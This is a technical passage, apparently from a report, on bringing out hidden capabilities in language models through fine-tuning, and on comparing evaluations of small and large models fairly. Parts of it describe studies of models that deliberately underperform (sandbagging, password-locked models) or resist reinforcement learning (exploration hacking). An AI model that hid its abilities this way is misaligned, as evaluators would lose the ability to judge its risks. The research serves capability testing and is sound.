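Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it can get good performance out of a model that refuses or deliberately does badly whatever the prompt. This makes it the strongest test of hidden ability but also the hardest to interpret, because the model may have learned the skill during fine-tuning.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each either reveal a skill or create one, so knowing the training method doesn't settle which happened. Supervised fine-tuning on good worked answers, as in distillation, can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. If this training keeps the model close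 to its starting point, it may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

### Experiments with planted abilities

Researchers can get round this problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so that they know it is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, each model imitated the answers of a weaker one. On an ordinary test, the locked coding model would have performed roughly as well as Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters.

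The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password.

| Task | Locked model | Model it imitated | Good answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | often one | close to the score with the password |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | often one | close to the score with the password |
| Explaining mistakes in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | a few | well below the score with the password |
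| MMLU exam questions | Mistral 7B | Pythia-7B | a few hundred | close to the score with the password |

MMLU probably took more examples because its answers are single letters, which carry little information and are easy to memorise. The shortfall on explaining mistakes seems to have come from the worked answers, since the researchers recovered nearly all of the lost performance when they instead used answers from the strong version of the model.

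Fine-tuning on 512 answers from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on some MMLU subjects improved performance on the rest, though less evenly. This transfer is useful for safety testing because an evaluator may have good answers to harmless questions in a field but not to dangerous ones.

Training on poor answers worked less well, however many there were. Models trained on the output of the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude, and they think this weakens the conclusions from that test. An evaluator testing a small model can nearly always get answers from a better one. For the most capable model, there may be no better model to supply them, and human experts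 may not be good enough. Fine-tuning could therefore underestimate the abilities of the largest models more than those of small ones.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to check attempts but no worked answers. In one version, the locked model made 640 attempts per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in mathematics because the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct attempts to reward. If one attempt in 10,000 is correct, a round of 640 has a 6 percent chance of containing a success.

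These results may be too optimistic for abilities that nobody deliberately trained into a model. The researchers had trained each model to perform the hidden skill well, which probably made the skill easy to bring out. They also ran a toy experiment with models of 18 million parameters, some of which learned the password rule from the start of training instead of having it added later. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data.

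*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a lock that was harder to break, based on circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing in chosen situations. Prompting could still reveal the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal values while it runs, could not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked, so a team that relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

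In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from AISI, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic made the test more realistic by splitting into two teams. One prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify those models. Prompting didn't reliably expose them, but training on a single correct answer to the test task consistently restored their full performance. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. A model might also hold back during training, as Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* with models they had taught to resist reinforcement learning.

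### How few parameters are enough

One good answer contains very little information, which suggests that these models already had the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested the same idea on ordinary models by limiting how many parameters the training could change. The researchers chose the parameters at random and measured

gap recovered = (score after limited training − score before) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before)

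Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 is one in 80 million. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about enough for two sentences of text. That is too little to hold a course in biochemistry, so most of the knowledge behind the improvement must have been in the model already.

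The researchers found that a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered. On a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, such a curve can be written as

gap recovered = 1 / (1 + (h/n)^s)

where n is the number of trained parameters, h is the number that recovers half the gap, and s sets how steep the curve is. To illustrate, take h = 100 and choose s = 0.64, so that 10,000 parameters recover 95 percent. The curve then gives 19 percent for 10 parameters and 81 percent for 1,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only about 4 points.

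The same type of curve fitted models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models, and it still fitted when the models had more inference compute. This is good evidence that a little training gives much of the gain from full training at any model size. Small models may still score lower than large ones, because the curve measures each model against its own fully trained score. A small model that rises from 20 to a fully trained score of 40 and a large one that rises from 50 to a fully trained score of 80 have both made their full gain.

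### Separating a revealed skill from a taught one

Someone with a handful of examples and a rented processor could bring out a model's hidden skill, whereas teaching it a new skill takes data that many people can't get. Evaluators can't tell from accuracy whether fine-tuning brought out a skill or taught it, so they need another measure.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the training put into the model. The evaluator shows the model each training example once, records its loss on that example before training on it, and compares this with its loss on new questions at the end:

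excess description length = sum over all examples of (loss before training on the example − final test loss)

The loss, measured in bits, is the number of binary digits needed to correct the model's prediction. Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and finish at 0.1 bits. The first reaches its final level after five examples, so its total loss above that level is 5 × 0.9, or 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, so its loss above that level averages 0.45 bits per question, or 450 bits in total. Both models have the same scores before and after training, but the second needed 100 times as much information, which suggests that it had to learn the skill.

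*Bits That Count* (2026) tested this measure on models of several families and sizes, with tasks from arithmetic to science questions. Revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. In controlled experiments, this pattern changed when the researchers varied what a model already knew about a task.

A small excess indicates a hidden skill only if the score also rose substantially. Donoway and colleagues show that a model trained on random answers also has an excess near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions. Learning the answer format also adds some information early in training, which could be mistaken for learning the subject. Fine-tuning doesn't always fix the format, as happened with the 1.1-billion-parameter model that read security logs. The method also assumes that every training example has a known answer, so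 it would need adapting for agents that learn from rewards over long tasks, which are some of the most worrying cases.

If anyone can download a model, the evaluator should also count skills that fine-tuning would teach it, provided an attacker has the resources to do that training. Measuring how much information is needed to teach a skill helps to estimate how difficult that would be.

### Training against size

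In 2024, evaluators gave 195 tasks to a series of agents built on GPT-4 to compare the effect of OpenAI's own training with that of later work on the agent. With a simple scaffold, the base model, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, scored about 5 percent. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, scored about 30 percent. The gain was 26 points before rounding, comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Better prompts, better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions added another 8 points, which could have been due to chance.

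The evaluators had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the training probably added less than the 26 points measured. The scaffolds were also primitive by today's standards. Training has since produced larger gains on some tasks. R1-Zero, for example, gained more than 50 points on a mathematics competition. But none of these measurements compared the effect of the same training across many model sizes.

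The clearest comparison of that kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people no model had tried to persuade. The open-weight models ranged from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers trained most of them for conversation in the same way, so differences between those models came mainly from their original training.

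The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a model's persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, only models with identical conversation training | 1.83 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A reward model chooses each reply, open-weight Llama models | 2.32 |
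| A reward model chooses each reply, closed models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open-weight Llama models | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Size did help, but each tenfold increase in training compute added only 1.59 points. At that rate, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to match the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that difference to training after the main run. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either version, so their explanation is an assumption, though a reasonable one.

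A reward model raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Based on the trend among models with identical conversation training, a 3-point gain without the reward model would take nearly 50 times as much compute, roughly the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and the 405-billion-parameter version.

This is weaker evidence of what small models can do than it first appears, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had fine-tuned it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. Fine-tuning the Llama models themselves on about 9,000 successful conversations produced no clear gain. So the experiment shows what a small model can do when a large model chooses among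 its replies, and someone running Llama on a laptop would not get the same result without access to a good reward model.

The experiment also doesn't show that the small model would outperform the larger one if both received the same elicitation effort. The 2.32-point gain is an average across the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter models, so the larger model received the same help. Closed models gained less, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the judge fewer distinct options to choose from.

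The more persuasive setups also tended to be less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's rate of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's, and the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 points. An evaluator who measured only persuasion would have missed this part of the harm.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Fine-tuning small models can also help predict what a bigger model will do, even when every small model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after fine-tuning, performance starts to improve in weaker models (those with higher loss), and that with more fine-tuning data it starts to improve in still weaker ones.

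They took snapshots of OpenLLaMA 3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, from different stages of its training. They fine-tuned each snapshot on different amounts of data and fitted

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the snapshot's loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, B is the score from guessing, and A is how fast the score rises once the ability appears. E(D) is the loss at which the ability appears. The researchers estimated the other constants from the data. They then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to get a prediction for models without fine-tuning, and checked it against the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

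With all the 3B snapshots, the predictions for four benchmarks fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. The researchers then removed the later snapshots to see how early they could have made the prediction. On MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, they could predict it from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear, while the other two benchmarks required models trained with about half of that needed compute.

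The allowed error of 0.1 nats is generous. By the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by that much at this scale takes roughly four or five times as much compute. A prediction made a factor of four in compute ahead could therefore count as a success and still be off by that whole factor. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. Even so, a fourfold lead is short when legal thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

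Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, even at 70 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuned versions to predict that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check this prediction. It applies only to models trained like Llama 2, which may have seen relatively little code. Greenblatt and colleagues had already used a selection of APPS problems to test a 7-billion-parameter model trained for coding. Snell and colleagues warn that their method may not transfer to distilled models or to agents that have to combine many skills, and these make up much of what evaluators now test.

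### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate what a capable attacker could make them do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who has expert staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in biology and in cybersecurity. They gave it suitable tools and its highest reasoning setting.

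The fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models but didn't advance the frontier much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models. Fine-tuning would probably have raised those models' scores, so gpt-oss may have added even less to what attackers could already do. OpenAI also expected only limited gains because gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning. That expectation fits the 2024 result for GPT-4, where further work added little once the developer had trained the model well, but it doesn't account for methods that people invent after the release.

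OpenAI tested only the larger model because it was more capable. This makes sense for judging whether the release as a whole is safe. But the test doesn't show how close gpt-oss-20b would come to the larger model with the same training, and an evaluator would need to know that to judge whether the smaller model deserves less concern.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that every leading developer should run tests like these. It says companies underestimate risk when they test a general model and skip versions trained for a particular dangerous task. According to the essay, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited public evidence that it did so. One reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on release day, because people keep building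 better scaffolds for it. The author agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions and don't seem to test those either. The objection is a good reason to repeat the tests later, but not for skipping a version the company could test now.

Redwood Research notes that capability-specific fine-tuning is less convenient because it requires separate work for each ability, while a developer can test many abilities with one non-refusing model by changing the prompts. A reasonable compromise is to start with the non-refusing model, then fine-tune for the abilities where it comes closest to a level of concern.

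### What fine-tuning costs at each size

Fine-tuning takes more compute as the number of active parameters rises. Training on 512 worked answers of 500 tokens each, with ten passes through the set, processes 2.56 million tokens. The figures below are for dense models and use the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, assuming H100 processors that achieve 40 percent of their peak speed. The memory column assumes 16 bytes per parameter, which is typical when training changes every parameter, because the computer must also store gradients and some running averages.

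| Parameters | Training FLOP | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.5 × 10^16 | 38 seconds | 16 GB |
| 8 billion | 1.2 × 10^17 | 5 minutes | 128 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.1 × 10^18 | 45 minutes | 1.1 TB |
| 405 billion | 6.2 × 10^18 | 4.3 hours | 6.5 TB |

Fine-tuning even the largest model takes little computation. Memory is the greater obstacle, since the 6.5 TB needed would fill about 80 processors with 80 GB each. Training only a small part of the model removes most of the memory needed beyond the model itself, but the 405-billion-parameter model would still take up about 810 GB in 16-bit form.

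Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to produce all the attempts. Generating 32,000 attempts, the number in the password experiment, at 20,000 tokens each would take 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP with gpt-oss-20b and 6.6 × 10^18 with gpt-oss-120b, again only 1.4 times as much. A serious elicitation effort might repeat this many times on longer tasks.

Preparing the data may cost more than the computation. A smaller model makes each training run cheaper, but preparing the data costs about the same and still requires knowing what to teach the model. Wallace and colleagues say that building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

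## Setting up and reporting a fair comparison

Better prompts and scaffolds, larger token budgets, and fine-tuning can each raise one model's score more than another's, so an evaluator who compares a small model with a large one has to decide what to keep the same. In a matched protocol, every model gets the same prompts, tools and budget. In a best-effort protocol, each model gets the best setup the evaluator can find for it within a stated limit on effort.

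### Matched and best-effort protocols

A matched protocol measures how much difference the model makes when nothing else changes. If the large model scores higher, the reason can't be that the evaluator wrote it a better prompt. But the shared setup may suit one model more than another, since a prompt that describes 20 tools might help a large model and lower a small one's score. The setup can also be restricted by the limits of a single model. McFadyen and colleagues made every model summarise its earlier work once the text reached 130,000 tokens, because the smallest context window among their models was 200,000. Any model with a larger window had to summarise sooner than it needed to.

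Some settings have no exact equivalent across companies. The same study ran Anthropic's models at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and OpenAI's at "high", and each company defines its own labels.

A best-effort protocol estimates the best performance each model can reach. This is usually the better guide to misuse risk, because an attacker will pick tools that suit the model. But the scores also depend on the evaluator's skill. Someone who has worked with one family of models for a year will probably get better results from it than from a family they started using last week.

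*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's score can depend on the scaffold. Models received the source code of real programs and had to find an input that would make the program take a particular branch (one outcome of a decision in the code). A checker reported to the model how close each attempt had come. The table gives, for four of the models, the percentage of 60 tasks solved with Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), with a generic scaffold called Terminus 2, and with the model developer's own scaffold.

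| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 10.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0 | 20.7 | not tested |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0 | 3.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 |

GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the Claude Code scaffold and lost to it with Terminus 2, though both comparisons were matched. This reversal could be due to chance, because each model had one attempt per task and GLM-5.2's lead with Claude Code was only four tasks. GLM-5.2's drop from 25 solved tasks with Claude Code to 6 with Terminus 2 is much too large to be due to chance.

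A developer's own scaffold does not always elicit the best performance from its model. Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max both did more than twice as well with a competitor's software.

Reporting both protocols helps explain a gap between models. If a small model trails in the matched test but catches up in the best-effort one, the shared setup probably limited its performance. If it trails by a similar amount in both, the gap more likely comes from the models themselves. The evaluator can check further by swapping the setups, so that the large model also runs with the prompts and tools chosen for the small one.

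### Which cost to match

"The same budget" can mean the same number of tokens, the same amount of computation, money or time, or the same hours of expert work. Two models with equal budgets by one of these measures can have very different budgets by another.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one attempt with Opus 4.5 would therefore pay for 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

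AISI also compared costs on shorter hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a ratio of 2.5. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of 45. The ratios for the long runs were 1.8 and 71, so the price of a long run is a poor guide to the cost of solving a task. The per-task figures favor the cheaper models because they exclude every task the cheaper model sometimes failed. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ from the advertised ones.

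The next table compares two hypothetical models that have the prices of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5. The small one has 5 billion active parameters and processes 3,000 tokens a second. The large one has 50 billion and processes 1,000. The large model gets one attempt of 10 million tokens at each task, and the table shows how many attempts of the same length the small model gets.

| Held equal | Large model's budget | Small model's attempts | Suits a question about |
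|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 1 | how well each model uses the same amount of text |
| FLOP | 10^18 | 10 | someone with a fixed set of processors |
| Money | $8.50 | 71 | someone who pays for access |
| Time | 2.8 hours | 3 | an attack that must finish before anyone notices |
| Expert hours | 20 hours of setup | decided separately | a team with few skilled people |

Suppose the small model has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will solve the task at least once 5 percent of the time if the evaluator matches tokens, 14 percent if they match time, 40 percent if they match FLOP and 97 percent if they match money. Whether it beats a large model that succeeds half the time depends entirely on the choice of unit. (This assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt.)

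Every unit has drawbacks. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens isn't quite the same amount of text for every model. Outsiders can't calculate FLOP for a closed model whose size they don't know. Prices change and include profit. Matching time means little unless the number of processors is also fixed, because someone can run many copies of a small model at once. Equal expert hours may leave one model less well prepared if it needs more work.

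Tokens are usually the best main unit because evaluators can count them for any model. A report that also gives the price and duration of a run lets readers convert the result to the unit they care about. Evaluators can also convert existing limits to tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues did by measuring how many tokens their models had used when a published limit would have stopped them. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens, and a limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench to about 7.3 million.

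### Choosing tasks and tuning the models

After choosing a protocol and a unit, the evaluator needs tasks that can separate the models. A task that every model solves, or that no model solves, adds nothing to the comparison. In the tests with Claude Code and a checker, Shi and colleagues found that all seven models they compared passed every task from two of the 16 groups and failed every task from four others.

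Such tasks can also bias a comparison between model sizes. On a very easy test, the large model starts near the maximum score and has little room to improve, so extra elicitation effort seems to help mainly the small model. On a very hard test, the small model may stay at zero whatever the evaluator does, so effort seems to help mainly the large one.

Partial credit can reveal differences between models whose pass rates are near zero. Without feedback from the checker, GLM-5.1 solved only one of the 60 SWE-Test tasks, but its inputs reached the right function in 30. A model whose inputs reached none of those functions could have had almost the same pass rate.

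To choose tasks, the evaluator can run a small pilot with every model at the lowest and highest effort, then drop most of the tasks on which the results don't differ. The final results should come from new runs, because some tasks will be kept only because a model got lucky in the pilot, and reusing those runs would count that luck in the results.

The next step is to set aside perhaps a third of the tasks as the development set. Related tasks should stay on the same side of the split, because if tasks from one program appeared in both parts, a prompt with good advice about that program would score better than it would on unfamiliar code.

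Each model should then get the same amount of tuning, such as 20 hours of work and 30 prompts. The evaluator should alternate between the models, because lessons from the first will help with the second. They should also log the time spent and every setup tried. AISI did not specifically optimise its setup for the open-weight models, and says it therefore probably underestimated them slightly. Even with equal hours, one model may still have an advantage, because an existing scaffold may already include months of work on its family of models.

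### The grid of models and effort levels

The evaluator now tests every model at every level of effort. The simplest comparison has two models and two levels, as in this invented example.

| Model | Default effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 35% |
| Large | 40% | 70% |

The numbers in this grid support either the claim that effort helps small models more or the claim that it helps large ones more.

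| Way of measuring the gain | Small model | Large model | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 25 | 30 | large |
| High score ÷ default score | 3.5 | 1.75 | small |
| Share of failures removed | 28% | 50% | large |
| Log-odds | 1.58 | 1.25 | small |

The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). This scale stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, so going from 1 to 2 percent is a much larger change than going from 50 to 51 percent.

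Percentage points are the natural scale when the number of tasks solved matters, such as when each success could cause harm. Ratios exaggerate changes near zero. For example, a model that goes from 1 success to 4 has quadrupled its score by solving three more tasks. Log-odds are useful for comparing gains from very different starting points. The evaluator should choose a scale before seeing the results and publish all the scores so that readers can apply a different one.

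Some questions don't depend on the scale. With high effort, the small model scores 35 percent, below the large model's default score of 40 percent, and it stays below on any of these scales. It is therefore easier to tell whether a small model tested with high effort can match a large model's default than to tell which model gains more, because the first question only requires comparing two scores.

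Real results can also point the same way on every scale. When Shi and colleagues gave models feedback from the checker, Kimi-K2.6 rose from 8.3 to 35 percent, while Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the study, rose from 50 to 55 percent. The weaker model gained more by all four measures. This is evidence about weaker and stronger models, but the study doesn't compare models by size.

### How certain is a five-point difference?

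In the invented grid, the large model gains 5 points more than the small one. Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the four scores are independent. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result, is then

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 100] = 0.088

or about 9 points. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −12 to +22 points, so the evaluator can't tell which model gained more. With independent scores, it would take about 1,200 tasks to reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. The difference between 35 and 40 percent has a standard error of 6.8 points, which leaves that question open as well.

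But the scores aren't really independent, because both models attempted the same tasks at both levels of effort. The evaluator can use this by calculating the difference separately for each task:

standard error = standard deviation of the task differences / √(number of tasks)

How much this pairing helps depends on which tasks the models solve. Two extreme patterns fit the same grid. In one, the tasks have the same order of difficulty for both models, so the small model's 35 successes are the 35 easiest tasks and the large model's 40 are the 40 easiest. In the other, high effort includes a tool that some tasks require, and all 25 of the small model's new successes are among the 30 that the large model gains.

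| Pattern | Standard error of 40 − 35 | Standard error of 30 − 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent scores | 6.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Same order of difficulty for everyone | 2.2 points | 7.4 points |
| A tool opens the same tasks to both | 7.4 points | 2.2 points |

Pairing makes a different comparison more precise in each pattern, and in one case it slightly increases the standard error. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the standard error from the task-level results rather than assume that using the same tasks made the comparison precise. A small standard error can still rest on few tasks. When the order of difficulty is the same for every model and effort level, the results of the small model at high effort and the large model at its default differ on only five tasks. If each of the five had been equally likely to favour either model, all of them would have favoured the same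 model one time in 16.

Repeated runs reduce another source of chance. With the same number of runs for every task,

standard error² = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / runs per task) / number of tasks

If a model scores 50 percent on 100 tasks with one run per task, the standard error is 5 points. Five runs per task reduce it to 2.2 points if the model has an even chance on every task. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, the standard error stays at 5 points, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. An evaluator who treated the 500 runs as 500 separate tasks would report 2.2 points in both cases.

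Item response models, which come from educational testing, are useful when different models took different tasks or when tasks vary widely in difficulty. The simplest version assumes that

log-odds of solving a task = model's ability under this setup − difficulty of the task

The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, and the gain from effort is the increase in ability. This gain may differ from the log-odds in the earlier table, because the log-odds of an average score aren't the average of the log-odds for each task. The evaluator also has to assume that effort helps equally on every task, which would be wrong for a tool that only some tasks need. With two models and 100 tasks, the evaluator has little data for estimating each task's difficulty, so paired differences are usually the safer choice.

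Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses an item response model to combine many benchmarks into one score. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) explains that the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark from any of the settings tested. This makes it closer to a best-effort comparison, but some models may have had far more effort spent on them than others.

### Crediting the model or the scaffold

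Suppose a company reports a score of 10 percent for the small model and 70 percent for the large model with its best scaffold. The 60-point difference comes from both the model and the effort, and an evaluator with the full grid can divide it between them. Changing the model first adds 30 points, from 10 to 40, and the effort then adds another 30. Changing the effort first adds 25 points, from 10 to 35, and the model then adds 35. Averaging the two orders attributes 32.5 points to the model and 27.5 to the effort. Neither order is more correct, so the evaluator should report both.

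An ablation, which removes one part of a scaffold, can show how much that part contributes if everything else stays the same. The evaluator should also test the basic setup with only that part added, because two parts may do the same job. Removing either one would then make little difference, even though the model needs at least one of them.

Both models should go through this process, which wasn't done in the earlier experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The checker in SWE-Test added 27 points to Kimi-K2.6's score and 5 to Qwen3.8-Max's, so testing either model alone would have given a misleading estimate of the checker's effect.

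A comparison can also easily change more than one thing at a time. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the combined effect of poor elicitation with a chain of nine changes that lowers a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8 to 9.9 percent. The step labelled "reasoning" also replaces Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4, and the step labelled "scaffold" also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 3.5 Sonnet. Six of the nine steps are estimates based on related tests. The researchers acknowledge all this and call the chain an illustration, but its steps are not reliable estimates of how much reasoning or a scaffold adds.

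### Checking for memorised answers

A model's training data may include the answers to a public test. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis that put the rate of leaked solutions at about 14 percent for a leading model on InterCode-CTF, the set of hacking challenges that Palisade's researchers used. Leaks could easily distort comparisons between model sizes, because larger models store more obscure facts and may have memorized more answers.

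The best protection against models having already seen the answers is a test whose answers nobody has published. For SWE-Test, the researchers found the target branches by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and they kept secret the inputs that reached those branches. Each target is a particular line in a particular build of a program, so a model is unlikely to have seen a solution. Using only recent tasks also works until developers train newer models on more recent text.

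For an existing test, the evaluator can change the names and numbers in some tasks without changing their difficulty, then compare how far each model's score falls. Comparing a model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ends gives similar evidence, provided the two groups are equally hard. The evaluator should also read a few successful attempts, especially very short ones, to see whether the model worked out the answer or produced it immediately.

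### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| The parser can't read one model's answers | Many empty answers, though the raw text contains correct ones |
| The shared scaffold suits one model | The order of the models changes with another scaffold |
| The budget is too small | One model's runs hit the limit much more often |
| The evaluator tuned too closely to the development set | Scores fall sharply on the test set |
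| The model remembers answers | Scores fall when names and numbers change |
| Missing runs distort the score | The models' percentages have different denominators |
| Repeated runs count as separate tasks | The standard error shrinks with every rerun |
| The tasks are too easy or too hard | Many tasks have the same result in every cell of the grid |

Missing runs are easy to overlook because percentages don't show them. Shi and colleagues excluded runs that produced no score. With Terminus 2, Kimi-K2.6 had one success and a reported rate of 3.7 percent, which implies that only about 27 of its 60 runs counted. If the other runs had counted as failures, its rate would have been 1.7 percent. The difference hardly matters near zero, but excluding the same share of runs could double a middling score. McFadyen and colleagues instead reran any attempt in which a single reply took longer than 90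 minutes, so those delays don't affect their results.

When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback, 34.5 percent of attempts on TerminalBench used their entire token budget, compared with fewer than 8 percent on the other four benchmarks in the main experiment. A larger budget would therefore be most likely to change the results on TerminalBench.

### What academic papers report

Readers can check for these failures only if researchers describe what they tested, and most published papers leave out much of this. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research database for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept the 18,574 that measured how well named language models performed in medicine, law, programming, education, science or other applied fields. A DeepSeek model coded the papers from their titles and abstracts, and also read the full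 text of the 4,766 that the researchers could get in readable form.

| What the paper said | Share | Papers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the evaluation, in the full text | 18.4% | 4,757 |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the abstract | 2.2% | 1,044 that tested a reasoning model |
| Whether reasoning was on, in the full text | 21.2% | 524 that tested a reasoning model |
| All the relevant settings, in the full text | 1.2% | 3,052 |
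| A conclusion about "AI" in general, in the abstract | 52.5% | 18,565 |

These rates mean a reader usually can't tell how hard the researchers tried to get good performance. If a paper tests a small model at its default settings and concludes that "AI" can't do a task, the failure could come from the model's size, the limited effort or the task itself. The odds of a paper drawing such a general conclusion also rose by about 23 percent a year.

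The audit also found that the best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the best available model on Epoch AI's index, which sets GPT-5 at 150. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The size of this gap is much less certain than its direction. Few papers gave an evaluation date, so for the rest the researchers assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52. Many papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT", which the researchers normally treated as a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Guessing the version from the publication date instead lowered the overall gap to about 9 points.

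The rates in the table don't depend on those assumptions, but they do depend on the accuracy of the coding. Two people checked a sample of 231 papers, and the researchers used the results to correct the share of general conclusions. One person's labels alone would have given a share of 50.2 percent, and the other's 58.6 percent. The search also covered only an estimated 60 percent of the relevant papers in two large subject categories.

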